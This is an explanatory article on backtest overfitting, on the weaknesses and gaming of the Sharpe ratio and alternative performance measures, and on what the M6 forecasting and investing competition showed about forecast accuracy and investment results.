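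Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and sold to clients. In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2017), they report that the Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73% between the backtest and live trading. It fell by over 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. This fits Jacquier and colleagues' theory, since complex strategies usually have more parameters to fit.

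Neither study can establish how much of the decline is due to bias, because a strategy may also decay when other traders discover it. If many people buy the same shares after the same signal, they push up the price before the last of them can trade, and the profit shrinks even if the original backtest was accurate.

McLean and Pontiff separated the two explanations in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They took 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict differences in returns between shares, and compared three periods for each: the years the original study used, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, average returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third.

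Selection bias should disappear as soon as the original data end, while most traders can't copy a strategy until they have read about it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on the bias, since some traders see early drafts or find the pattern themselves, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by readers. On these figures, bias accounts for at most 45% of the total decline.

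Other evidence supports the trading explanation. Returns held up better after publication for strategies concentrated in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where copying is harder. Selection bias alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The split between selection bias and trading isn't exact, though, because trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have weakened the predictors even without publication.

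McLean and Pontiff's predictors had passed peer review, and many had decades of data behind them, so the 26% figure doesn't apply to backtests in general. A model chosen from hundreds using a few years of returns could easily lose its entire Sharpe ratio, even if nobody else traded on it.

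## Which risks do the two measures miss, and how can they be gamed?

Cumulative profit and the Sharpe ratio summarise only recorded gains and losses, so neither reflects a large loss that could have happened but didn't. Both also reward exposure to a rising market as if it were forecasting skill. A trader can raise the Sharpe ratio without forecasting anything, by selling insurance against crashes or changing the size of positions after a good or bad start. Other measures fix some of these faults, but they rely on the same record of returns.

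### Rare large losses

Suppose that each month a strategy has a 1% chance of losing 50%, and that in all other months its excess return averages 1% with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The probability of 36 months without such a loss is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. The record would then show a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 2 and an annual ratio of nearly 7.

The strategy's true annual ratio is about 0.33, because crashes lower the average return to 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 50%, or 0.49% a month, and raise the standard deviation from 0.5% to 5.1%. A three-year record hardly ever produces a ratio near 0.33. There is a 25% chance of one crash, in which case the strategy loses 15% of a fixed stake and its annual ratio is about −0.17. A much better forecasting model, with a true ratio of 1, would rank below this strategy in about 70% of three-year tests.

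The usual corrections for luck don't reveal the risk of a crash. Lo's standard error for a ratio of 6.9 over three years is about 1, which gives a 95% interval from 5 to 9. Mertens's formula gives the same result because the returns show no skewness until a crash occurs. Allowing for a search of 10,000 models also makes little difference, since the best of 10,000 unskilled models would have an expected ratio of only 2.2 over three years.

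Knowing how the strategy makes its money is more useful. If it can lose 50% in a month, one such crash every 51 months would cancel its average profit. At that frequency, the chance of seeing no crash in 36 months is still 49%. The record therefore can't establish that the strategy makes money, even with a t-statistic of 12.

Rescaling to a common volatility makes the danger worse. Without a crash, the strategy's volatility is only 1.7% a year, so a trader who wanted 10% would borrow to hold a position 5.8 times as large. A 50% loss on that position would be almost three times the trader's capital.

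#### Lo's option-selling fund

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, used real market prices to build a hypothetical fund with this kind of risk, which he named Capital Decimation Partners. The fund sold put options on the S&P 500. A put gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, the strike, so the seller collects a premium and has to pay out if the index ends below the strike. The puts had strikes about 7% below the current index and expired within three months.

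| January 1992 to December 1999 | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund did no forecasting, but it beat the index on both cumulative profit and the Sharpe ratio, even through a market crisis. It lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, then gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months. But its eight-year record includes no crash like the one in October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about a fifth in one day.

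A list of the fund's holdings might not expose the risk. Lo describes a second hypothetical fund that sold no options. It held 7,057 shares of one company at a price of $40, and 33,013 three weeks later, when the price had dropped to $36.50. It sold shares as the price recovered. Lo chose these trades to reproduce the payoff from selling a put with a strike of $25, although they look like the result of forecasting a rebound. A return-forecasting model that predicts a larger rebound after every fall could unintentionally create a similar exposure if positions are sized in proportion to its forecasts.

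Spreading money across several strategies may not remove this risk, because they can all lose at once. In another of Lo's examples, two funds have unrelated returns except in rare crises that hit both. If a crisis has a 0.1% probability and its effect on returns has ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary returns, the correlation between the funds is below 0.01 overall but about 0.91 during a crisis.

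### Raising the ratio without information

The Sharpe ratio treats unusually large gains as risk. The six-month strategy in the earlier worked example had a monthly ratio of 0.50. A seventh month with an excess return of 2% would raise the ratio to 0.66, but an excess return of 20% would lower it to 0.44.

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how strong this effect is by imagining analysts with perfect foresight within each industry. Every year from 1981 to 1999, the analysts bought the half of the companies that would do better and shorted the rest. They never lost money, and they gained about 64% a year in the typical industry. But the gains varied from year to year, so a fund that divided its money equally between industries had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26. The strategy with the hidden 50% crash would probably have a higher ratio over three years.

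A trader can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the largest gains in exchange for a steady income. One way is to sell call options, which give the buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate the effect for an index with an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 15%, when the riskless rate is 5%. They assume that the options sell at theoretically fair prices and that the trader has no information about future returns.

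Holding the index alone gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling calls on 84% of the holding, at a strike close to the current price, raises it to 0.731. The best combination of one call and one put raises it to 0.743. In that combination, the trader sells calls on 77% of the holding, at a strike 12% above the current price, and sells 2.58 puts per unit of the index, at a strike 12% below the current price. Once the index has fallen by 12%, the trader loses about 3.6 percentage points for each further point it falls.

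Combinations of options on this index can raise the true ratio to at most 0.748, an improvement of less than a fifth. The measured ratio can rise by far more if the record happens to contain no crash. Goetzmann and colleagues mention Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund whose manager claimed "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry" in 1998. The fund had apparently sold puts on US share indices. One of its investors, the Art Institute of Chicago, lost nearly $43 million.

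#### Changing risk after gains or losses

A trader who is partway through a test can also improve the final ratio by changing the size of positions. Let S₁ be the Sharpe ratio per period so far and S₂ the ratio the trader expects from now on. If the average profit so far is positive, the final ratio is highest when the trader aims for an average future profit of

past average × (1 + 1/S₁²) ÷ (1 + 1/S₂²)

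For example, suppose a trader is halfway through a test with monthly returns, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 at a volatility of 10%, and expects a ratio of 0.5 in the second half. Keeping positions the same size would give a final ratio of about 0.75. Cutting them roughly in half would give 0.78, because smaller positions in the second half give the lucky first half more weight.

The effect is larger after a bad start. If the trader lost 2% a year in the first half, keeping the same positions would give a final ratio of about 0.15. Making the positions five times as large in the second half would give 0.32, because the early losses would be small compared with the later gains. The investor would bear five times the risk in that half, even though the trader's forecasts are no better.

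*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a manager who makes a lucky gain and then holds only riskless assets. In the example with a first-half ratio of 1.0, if the trader expects a ratio of 0.5 in the second half, continuing would give a final ratio of 0.75 and stopping would give 0.69. But if the trader has no skill, continuing would give about 0.49, so the best choice is to stop.

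This kind of gaming harms investors whose horizon is longer than the test period. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* considers managers whose pay depends on the ratio. In its numerical experiments, investors lost a significant amount even when their horizon was only slightly longer than the manager's. Entrants in forecasting contests with risk-adjusted scores have similar incentives. A researcher could also cause this gaming by accident, by training a trading model to maximise the Sharpe ratio and letting its positions depend on past profits.

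*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) reports that gaming has a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading costs are high. Smoothing the reported returns raises the Sharpe ratio without any trading.

### A measure that is harder to game

The 2007 article also proposes an alternative, the manipulation-proof performance measure:

Θ = ln(average of [(1 + r) ÷ (1 + r_f)]^(1 − γ)) ÷ ((1 − γ) × Δt)

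Here r is the strategy's return in each period, r_f is the riskless return, Δt is the length of a period in years, and γ is the investor's risk aversion, which can't equal 1. The result is the certain annual return above the riskless rate that the investor would value as much as the strategy. With γ = 3, a month that gains 1% contributes 0.98 to the average and a month that loses 50% contributes 4, so one crash outweighs many small gains.

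Rácz explains that four properties make the measure resistant to gaming. A higher return in any period raises the score, so large gains never lower it. The measure penalises risk, so a trader can't raise the expected score simply by borrowing more. Each period's contribution depends only on that period's return, which means a trader with no information gains nothing by changing risk after a good or bad start. The formula is also consistent with a standard theory of market prices, in which a trader without information can't raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark.

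The cost is that the researcher has to choose γ. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, shows that for normally distributed returns the measure is

average excess return − ½γσ²

where σ is the volatility. Suppose that one model earns 5% a year with a volatility of 5%, and another earns 12% with a volatility of 20%. With γ = 2, their scores are 4.75% and 8%. With γ = 4, they are 4.5% and 4%, so the order reverses. The 2007 article used values from 2 to 4, while empirical estimates of risk aversion range from about 0.2 to 10. Researchers can reduce this freedom by using the value that would make an investor content to hold the benchmark. For a share index with an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 16%, that is about 0.06 ÷ 0.16², or 2.3.

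Unlike the Sharpe ratio, the measure also changes when a trader doubles every position, so researchers must choose a common scale before comparing forecasts.

With γ = 3, the true score of the strategy with the 50% crash is −6.3% a year, so an investor would do better holding Treasury bills than putting all their money in the strategy. The formula for normal returns gives +1.2%, so most of the penalty comes from the rare crashes. The extra penalty is small for less extreme returns. In Maillard's calculations with γ = 3 and a monthly volatility of 6%, one unit of negative skewness raises the penalty for risk by about 3%.

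But the measure gives the right answer only if the crash is in the data. On a record with no crash, the strategy scores +11.9%, higher than the expected score of about 8.5% for a model with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%. "Manipulation-proof" means that a trader without information can't raise the expected score, averaged over records with and without crashes. Someone who compares two models on a single three-year record can still be misled.

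#### The doubt ratio

A high value of a related statistic, the doubt ratio, can flag a suspiciously smooth record. The ratio is approximately 2 × average excess return ÷ variance + 1. It is about 800 for the crash strategy until the crash, compared with 21 for a model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%. Rácz reports that Stephen Brown and co-authors found doubt ratios above 150 for 34 of the 1,710 hedge funds in their sample, and that other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those 34.

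However, the doubt ratio depends on position size. If the honest model traded at a volatility of 1%, its ratio would be 201, above the threshold.

### Negative ratios

When a model's average excess return is negative, higher volatility improves its Sharpe ratio. Suppose two models both have an average excess return of −2% a year, one with a volatility of 20% and the other with 5%. Their Sharpe ratios are −0.1 and −0.4, so the riskier model ranks higher.

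Sharpe's defense of such rankings assumes that investors will combine the models with Treasury bills to reach the same volatility. That argument doesn't help a researcher choosing model settings from a period in which every version lost money. Adding random trades with no expected profit and a volatility of 19.4% would raise the second model's ratio from −0.4 to −0.1, so an automated search for the highest ratio would favor settings that add noise.

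Like the Sharpe ratio, the Sortino and Calmar ratios can rank the riskier of two losing models higher, because they divide a negative average by a measure of risk. The manipulation-proof measure subtracts a penalty for risk instead. With γ = 3, it gives scores of −8% and −2.4%, so the less volatile model ranks higher.

### Market exposure and forecasting skill

A regression can split a strategy's profit into the part that comes from market exposure and the part that doesn't:

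strategy's excess return = α + β × market's excess return + residual

The slope, beta, is the strategy's exposure to the market. It equals the correlation between the two returns times the ratio of the strategy's volatility to the market's. The intercept, alpha, is the average return left after removing that exposure. Dividing alpha by the volatility of the residual gives the appraisal ratio, which, like the Sharpe ratio, doesn't depend on leverage.

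The table shows an invented five-year test during a strong market.

| | Market | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess return | 12% | 11% | 4% |
| Volatility | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with the market | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Beta | 1 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0 | 1.6% | 4% |
| Appraisal ratio | – | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Model A scores higher than model B on both measures. Its cumulative profit is 55% of the stake, against 20% for model B, and its Sharpe ratio is higher than both model B's and the market's. But its beta is 0.9 × 13 ÷ 15, or 0.78, so market exposure that an index fund could have provided accounts for 0.78 × 12%, or 9.4 points, of its 11% annual return. Model B's profit is all alpha. The best possible Sharpe ratio from combining the market with model A is 0.85, compared with 0.94 for model B.

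The five-year test is too short to prove that either model has skill, since the t-statistic of alpha is about 0.6 for model A and 1.1 for model B. Removing the market's return often weakens apparently strong results like these, which matters when language models are tested by trading in rising markets.

Alpha can mislead too. Doubling every position doubles it, so it isn't suitable for ranking models with different leverage. Options can also create alpha without any forecasting skill. Goetzmann and colleagues show that a strategy with the highest ratio obtainable from options has an alpha equal to

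average excess return × (1 − S_B² ÷ S*²)

where S_B is the index's Sharpe ratio and S* is the strategy's. In their example with ratios of 0.631 and 0.748, alpha is 29% of the average excess return. The regression doesn't expose Lo's hypothetical fund either. His figures imply a beta of about 1 and an alpha of more than 2% a month.

A single beta assumes the same exposure in rising and falling markets. Lo estimated separate betas for indices of hedge funds from 1996 to 1999. Funds that held emerging-market shares had a beta of 0.16 when the S&P 500 rose and 1.49 when it fell, so they gained little from rallies but lost heavily in declines. A model that times the market successfully should have a higher beta in rising markets than in falling ones.

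Sources of return other than the market also need no forecasting model. A researcher can add them to the regression, as Nagel did with a simple momentum strategy.

### What the alternative measures repair

Researchers have proposed dozens of other scores. The table compares the most common ones with a newer proposal, the discriminant ratio.

| Measure | Calculation | What it repairs | What it makes worse |
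|---|---|---|---|
| Sortino ratio | Average excess return ÷ typical size of losses | Large gains no longer count as risk | Depends on fewer observations |
| Omega | Average gain above a threshold ÷ average shortfall below it | Uses the whole distribution of returns | Ranking depends on the threshold |
| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall from a previous peak | Shows losses that build up over time | Depends on one episode and ignores profit |
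| Calmar ratio | Average return ÷ maximum drawdown | Compares drawdown with profit | Still depends on one episode |
| Expected log growth | Average of ln(1 + R) | Allows for compounding and ruin | Changes with leverage and tolerates high volatility |
| Discriminant ratio | Return relative to tail risk, compared with buy-and-hold | Allows for skewness and the asset's own performance | Unstable when buy-and-hold earns almost nothing |

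The Sortino ratio's denominator is the square root of the average squared loss, with gains counted as zero. This fixes the problem with the perfect-foresight analysts but makes hidden crashes harder to detect. Until the crash strategy crashes, its expected annual Sortino ratio is around 90, compared with about 1.8 for an honest model with a Sharpe ratio of 1. About 44% of its crash-free three-year records would contain no losing month, which would make the denominator zero and the ratio undefined.

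Unlike the Sharpe ratio and the final profit, drawdown depends on the order of the returns. Suppose two models each gain 2% in six months of the year and lose 1% in the other six, so their total profit and Sharpe ratio are identical. If returns are added rather than compounded, the worst drawdown is 1 percentage point for a model that alternates between gains and losses, and 6 points for one that has all its losses in a row. The second pattern might be bad luck or a sign that the model fails in certain market conditions.

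Expected log growth is the limit of the manipulation-proof measure as γ approaches 1. For the crash strategy, it is about 3.5% a year, compared with an average return of 5.9%. It is highest when the trader invests about 98% of their capital. But for ordinary strategies, maximizing expected log growth means taking more risk than most investors would accept. With normally distributed returns and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, growth is highest at a volatility of about 50% a year.

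Macrosynergy's *Measuring the value-added of algorithmic trading strategies* summarises Jean Dessain's case for the discriminant ratio. Dessain objects that the Sharpe and Sortino ratios depend on how well the underlying asset performed, which makes it hard to compare models that traded different assets or in different periods. He starts by dividing a strategy's return by its value-at-risk, the loss that it should exceed only rarely, with an adjustment for skewness and fat tails. Calling this ratio A for the model and H for buying and holding the same asset,

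discriminant ratio = 1 + (A − H) ÷ |H|

A value above 1 means the model beat buy-and-hold. Dessain also splits the ratio into one part for higher returns and another for lower risk, which shows whether a model made more money or just spent less time in the market.

Dividing by H makes the discriminant ratio unstable. If A is 0.30, the ratio is 1.5 when H is 0.20 but 30 when H is 0.01, although the model's own performance is the same. The ratio also doesn't separate alpha from beta. If returns were normally distributed, model B in the earlier table would score below 1 against the market, even though all its profit was alpha.

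The adjustment for skewness and fat tails relies on the sample, so it can't reflect a crash that hasn't happened. Estimating how often rare losses occur takes a very long record. By Lo's method, estimating the crash strategy's 1% monthly probability of a crash with a standard error of half a percentage point would take 396 months, or 33 years.

### Do the measures rank models differently?

Several studies suggest that the choice of measure hardly matters in practice. Eling and Schuhmacher (2007) found very high correlations between the hedge fund rankings produced by different measures, including the Sharpe ratio. Caporin and Lisi (2011), in *Comparing and Selecting Performance Measures Using Rank Correlations*, found that most traditional measures ranked American shares almost exactly as the Sharpe ratio did.

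We should expect this agreement when returns are close to normal. The mean and standard deviation then determine the whole distribution, and the Sortino ratio and Omega with a threshold of zero both rise whenever the Sharpe ratio does. So switching between these measures is unlikely to change the ranking much for ordinary long-short models on liquid assets.

The agreement doesn't extend to every measure. Caporin and Lisi compared 80 measures and treated two as different if their rank correlation was below about 0.82. They found that 57 were redundant and 23 were not, and the set of redundant measures changed over time. Over ten years, for a family of ratios that includes Omega, the rankings at a threshold of −2% a month had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the rankings at +2%. The ten-year comparison covered 1,236 shares that were in the S&P 1500 at the end of the period, so it left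 out companies that had failed. The measures might have disagreed more on those companies.

Zakamulin disputes Eling and Schuhmacher's conclusion in *The Choice of Performance Measure Does Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds* (2010) and tries to explain why their correlations were so high. *Assessing Hedge Fund Performance* ranked 149 hedge funds by ten measures. The rankings were strongly correlated, but many funds still changed rank or moved to a different decile.

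Two measures can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about which model is best. Suppose two measures put 99 of 100 models in the same order, but one ranks the remaining model first and the other ranks it last. Their rank correlation is still 0.94. A researcher who wants to pick one model should therefore check whether the measures agree about the top-ranked models.

Several measures can also agree and still miss a risk that is absent from the data. If the crash strategy went three years without a crash, its Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios would probably all be higher than those of a model with no hidden crash risk and a true Sharpe ratio of 1.

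## What did the M6 competition find when it scored forecasts and portfolios together?

The M6 competition was a year-long public contest in which teams forecast the returns of 100 assets and chose portfolios from the same assets. Its organisers wanted to learn whether more accurate forecasters are also better investors, and they found almost no relationship between forecast accuracy and investment performance. This is limited evidence that accuracy doesn't help investors, because one year is too short to reveal small differences in investing skill, many teams chose portfolios that had little to do with their forecasts, and some of the most accurate forecasts mainly predicted which assets would be volatile, not which would rise.

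### The two scores

The organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, chose 50 shares from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, bonds or other assets. The contest ran live from March 2022 to February 2023, in twelve rounds of four weeks. Because the returns hadn't happened yet, no team could tune a model to them the way a researcher can in a backtest.

Before each round, a team estimated the probability that each of the 100 assets would rank in each quintile (fifth) by return over the next four weeks. It also gave each asset a portfolio weight, positive for a long position and negative for a short one. The absolute values of the weights had to add up to between 25% and 100% of capital. If a team sent nothing new, its previous entry stayed in force. Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, only 26 sent a new entry in every round, and 39 sent just one.

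The organisers measured the forecasts with the ranked probability score. For one asset it is

RPS = ⅕ × [(Q₁ − F₁)² + (Q₂ − F₂)² + … + (Q₅ − F₅)²]

F₁ is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in the lowest quintile, F₂ the probability that it finishes in one of the lowest two, and so on. Each Q is 1 if the asset finished in that range and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. The benchmark forecast gave every quintile a probability of 20%. It scored 0.24 on each asset that finished in the top or bottom quintile, 0.12 on each in the second or fourth, and 0.08 on each in the middle, for an average of 0.16 over the 100 assets.

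For portfolios, the organisers used a variant of the information ratio that subtracts neither a benchmark return nor a riskless rate:

M6 ratio = sum of daily log returns ÷ standard deviation of daily log returns

The benchmark portfolio held all 100 assets in equal amounts. A combined ranking, the duathlon, averaged each team's forecasting and investing ranks.

### Converting the ratio

The sum of the returns is the number of days times the average return, so the M6 ratio is the number of days times the daily Sharpe ratio and grows with the length of the contest. A team with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05 would score 1 after a round of 20 days and 12 after the full 240 days, although its annual Sharpe ratio would be 0.79 in both cases. Makridakis and colleagues describe the scores as annualised, but the benchmark's return of 0.5% and daily standard deviation of 1.2% give a ratio of about 0.4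 without any annualisation.

Multiplying a full-year score by √252 and dividing by 240 converts it into a conventional annual Sharpe ratio. The table gives this ratio for the benchmark and for the teams that didn't copy it.

| | M6 ratio | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark portfolio | 0.453 | 0.03 |
| Average team | −3.4 | −0.23 |
| Standard deviation across teams | 9.8 | 0.65 |

### What the teams achieved

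Of the 163 teams, 38 beat the benchmark forecast, 47 beat the benchmark portfolio and 11 beat both. If success at forecasting had nothing to do with success at investing, we would expect about the same number to beat both (38 × 47 ÷ 163 ≈ 11).

The best forecasting score was 0.1565, only 2.2% better than the benchmark's. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) describes an entry that finished eighth in forecasting, with a score of 0.1573. It finished 36th in investing, with an M6 ratio of 1.301, which is a Sharpe ratio of 0.09. Those two ranks were enough for fifth place in the duathlon.

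Across the 138 teams that submitted forecasts of their own, the correlation between the ranked probability score and the M6 ratio was 0.04. If more accurate forecasters had better portfolios, the correlation would be negative, because a lower ranked probability score means a better forecast while a higher M6 ratio means a better portfolio. If the teams were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.20.

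Makridakis and colleagues also calculated the correlation between forecast and portfolio scores for the teams with the best combined ranks. It was 0.7 for the top 20% and 0.12 for the top 5%. They interpreted the 0.7 as a sign that these teams had both better forecasts and better portfolios. That interpretation holds only if they reversed the sign of one score, because a positive correlation between the raw scores means that the better forecasters among these teams tended to have worse portfolios.

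Selecting teams by combined rank also creates a trade-off between the two scores. A team with a mediocre forecasting rank can get into the top 20% only if its investing rank is very good, and vice versa. Even if the two ranks were unrelated across all teams, this selection would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the raw scores. The top 5% is about seven teams, too few to support a conclusion.

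None of the five best forecasters was among the five best investors, according to the list of winners on the University of Nicosia's *M6 conference* page. This is also weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of 163 teams would have no team in common in their top fives about 85% of the time.

Across the contest's 148 teams, the rank correlation between the M6 ratio and total return was 0.94, so either measure would have put most teams in nearly the same order. Among the top 20% by M6 ratio, the correlation was only 0.55, partly because correlations tend to shrink within a narrow group. The choice of measure therefore mattered most near the top of the ranking, where prizes were awarded.

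### How much was luck?

A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. If every team had the same true ratio and the teams' returns were independent, their measured ratios would have a standard deviation of about 1. The actual standard deviation was 0.65. Most teams were mainly long in the same assets, so their returns were correlated. With an average correlation of about 0.6, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.65.

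In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio. The standard test was unusable because it gave a false positive every time in simulations with 163 equally good teams and one year of data. He set new thresholds by repeatedly reversing the signs of randomly chosen portfolios, which removes any skill. The corrected test had about the right error rate and gave a p-value of 0.926 on the real data, so the scores differed no more than luck would explain.

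Staněk also simulated 163 teams with random portfolios and calculated their scores from the real M6 returns. Their scores had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 9.4 for the real teams. The 99th percentile averaged 29.8 in the simulations and was 26.2 in the contest. The simulated and real scores agree partly because Staněk chose the mix of long and short positions to match features of the real scores.

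None of this proves that the teams were equally skilled, because a contest of this length would usually fail to identify a very good investor. In another of his simulations, a team with an expected M6 ratio of 18.3, or a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, finished first only 6.8% of the time and missed the top 20 more than half the time.

*Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the results as conventional annual Sharpe ratios for 161 teams. The ratios ranged from −1.78 to 2.49, with a median of −0.17. The paper put the benchmark's return at −1.1% instead of +0.5%, which changes the benchmark's ratio from 0.03 to −0.06. This difference is trivial next to a standard error of 1.

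No team had a significantly positive alpha against seven market indices, including indices of hedge funds, although the largest alpha was 29.8% a year. Fifteen teams had significantly negative alphas, but none remained significant after a correction for testing 161 teams. Most teams had lower risk-adjusted returns than randomly selected portfolios.

### Winning with a negative expected return

Filip Staněk won the duathlon, placing fourth in forecasting and sixth in investing. In *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*, Staněk (2024) explains that he tried several ways of turning his forecasts into portfolios before the contest, but none passed a backtest. He instead chose positions that would raise his chance of a high rank. The prizes encouraged this, because the top five teams over the year won money and a team that finished last was no worse off than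 one that finished 20th.

Traders usually gamble by taking bigger positions, but this had little effect on the investment score because returns were divided by their standard deviation. Staněk instead varied how closely his returns followed those of his rivals, whose positions were about three-quarters long. If a team far behind holds the same long positions as the leaders, the gap stays about the same whether the market rises or falls. If it goes short, it catches up when the market falls and drops further behind when the market rises. A team near the top benefits from copying its rivals, because they then have little chance of overtaking it.

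Staněk put 0.25% of capital into every asset and changed only the signs. He was long in all 100 assets for four rounds and then short in ten of them for three rounds. His combined rank was getting worse by round eight, so he shorted all 100. The benchmark portfolio lost 7.3% in that round, which he calls a coincidence. He went long in everything for the last four rounds to protect his improved rank.

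The benchmark portfolio returned 0.5% over the year, with an M6 ratio of 0.453. A trader who shorted it in round eight and held it for the other eleven rounds would have made about 15%, with a ratio of about 13.

Staněk kept his positions at a total of 25% of capital, the minimum, because a large loss lowers log returns more than an equally large gain raises them. He estimates that holding the benchmark portfolio at a quarter of its size added about 0.07 to the M6 ratio per round. Over twelve rounds this comes to about 0.8, so a team could have beaten the benchmark by holding the same assets in smaller amounts.

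In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk calculated which strategy would be most likely to reach a given rank against 162 teams with random portfolios that were slightly more long than short. The table compares two of these strategies with some alternatives.

| Strategy | Expected M6 ratio | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-20 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random portfolio | 3.0 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
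| Equal amounts in every asset | 6.4 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Skilled forecaster | 11.8 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Designed to finish first | −6.8 | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| Designed to reach the top 20 | −2.7 | 0.5% | 14.4% |

The strategy designed to finish first wins about three times as often as a random portfolio and slightly more often than the skilled forecaster, whose expected ratio is almost twice that of holding every asset. The strategy also finishes near the bottom unusually often. Holding every asset has a higher expected ratio than a random portfolio but rarely wins, because when it does well, other portfolios tend to do well too.

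When Staněk resampled the real M6 returns and portfolios, the strategy designed to finish first won 5.9% of the time. That figure probably overstates its usual chances, because below-average returns that year favoured short positions. He estimates that acting strategically raised his own entry's chance of a top-20 place in investing from 12% to at most 19%, and he attributes his rank mostly to luck.

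The real rankings show the same pattern. Teams with a below-median share of long positions took 24 of the 25 top-five places in the quarterly and full-year rankings, but they were also unusually common at the bottom. *M6 investment challenge* (Staněk, 2025), the published version of the analysis, reports that teams with more short positions were over eight times as likely to rank at the top. The winning teams' positions are therefore a poor guide to good investing.

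Smaller or more equal prizes might not remove the incentive. Staněk cites experiments by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which people adjusted their risk to their rank just as much when rank earned them no money. Schneider and colleagues point out that professional managers have a reason to be more careful, because they want to keep collecting fees for years.

### Why were accuracy and investment results unrelated?

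A year with 138 teams should have been enough to reveal a large effect of accuracy on investment results. If the teams' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3 and depended only on accuracy, the expected correlation between the measured ratios, which had a standard deviation of 0.65, and the ranked probability score would be about −0.46 (−0.3 ÷ 0.65). That is far outside the interval of −0.13 to 0.20. A link a quarter as strong would give a correlation of about −0.12, which is inside the interval and so can't be ruled out.

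The ranked probability score is also a poor measure of how useful a forecast is to a trader. Most of the differences in teams' scores came from bad forecasts. The average score was 0.179, well above the benchmark's 0.16 (lower is better), while the best was only slightly below the benchmark. Overconfidence probably explains much of this variation, and even the 38 teams that beat the benchmark were overconfident on average. A team that gives its favourite assets a 90% chance of finishing in the top quintile will usually score much worse than one that gives the same assets 25%, but both teams might buy the same portfolio.

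Forecasts can score well, however, without containing any information about direction. Suppose half the assets are volatile, with probabilities of 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% for the five quintiles, and half are calm, with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%. A forecaster who knows only which assets are volatile would have an expected score of 0.155, better than the best team's score in the contest. But every asset is as likely to finish near the top as near the bottom, so the forecasts give no reason to go long or short.

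Staněk found that the accuracy of his forecasts came entirely from predicting volatility. Vilar found the same of his own forecasts and calls forecasting performance in the contest "largely non-actionable". Volatility forecasts could still help a trader control risk, which the M6 ratio rewards, but only if the trader's rule for choosing positions uses them.

Many teams had no such rule. Makridakis and colleagues measured whether each team put more money into assets that it expected to rank highly. The connection was at least moderately strong for 59 of the 163 teams. For 42 there was essentially none, and 16 tended to bet against their own forecasts. Most of the others had a weak connection or had submitted the benchmark forecast. Teams whose portfolios closely followed their forecasts tended to invest better than those whose portfolios didn't, but the two groups' results overlapped widely.

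This and the lack of directional information in the forecasts are together the best-supported explanation for the lack of correlation. A team has little reason to trade on forecasts that don't distinguish winners from losers. The contest therefore couldn't show what a directional forecast is worth to someone who uses it consistently.

The organisers applied the same position rule to every team's forecasts, using a model of risk to build the portfolio with the highest expected Sharpe ratio. They then sorted the entries in each round into five groups by the information coefficient of their forecasts.

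| Typical information coefficient | Median ratio, submitted portfolio | Median ratio, rebuilt portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The rebuilt portfolios did better when the forecasts were right and worse when they were wrong. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that good forecasts can improve investment results if a trader measures risk properly. But they sorted the forecasts after seeing the returns, and no trader knows in advance which group a forecast will fall into. The five medians average 0.30 for the submitted portfolios and 0.12 for the rebuilt ones, so the common rule didn't help overall.

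A trader could more plausibly identify teams that forecast well over many rounds. For the ten best forecasters over the whole contest, rebuilding the portfolios from their forecasts raised the average ratio from 0.23 to 0.87, but the median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50. For the ten best investors, replacing the submitted portfolios with ones built from their own forecasts lowered the average ratio from 2.05 to 0.65. The organisers suspect that luck contributed to these investors' success.

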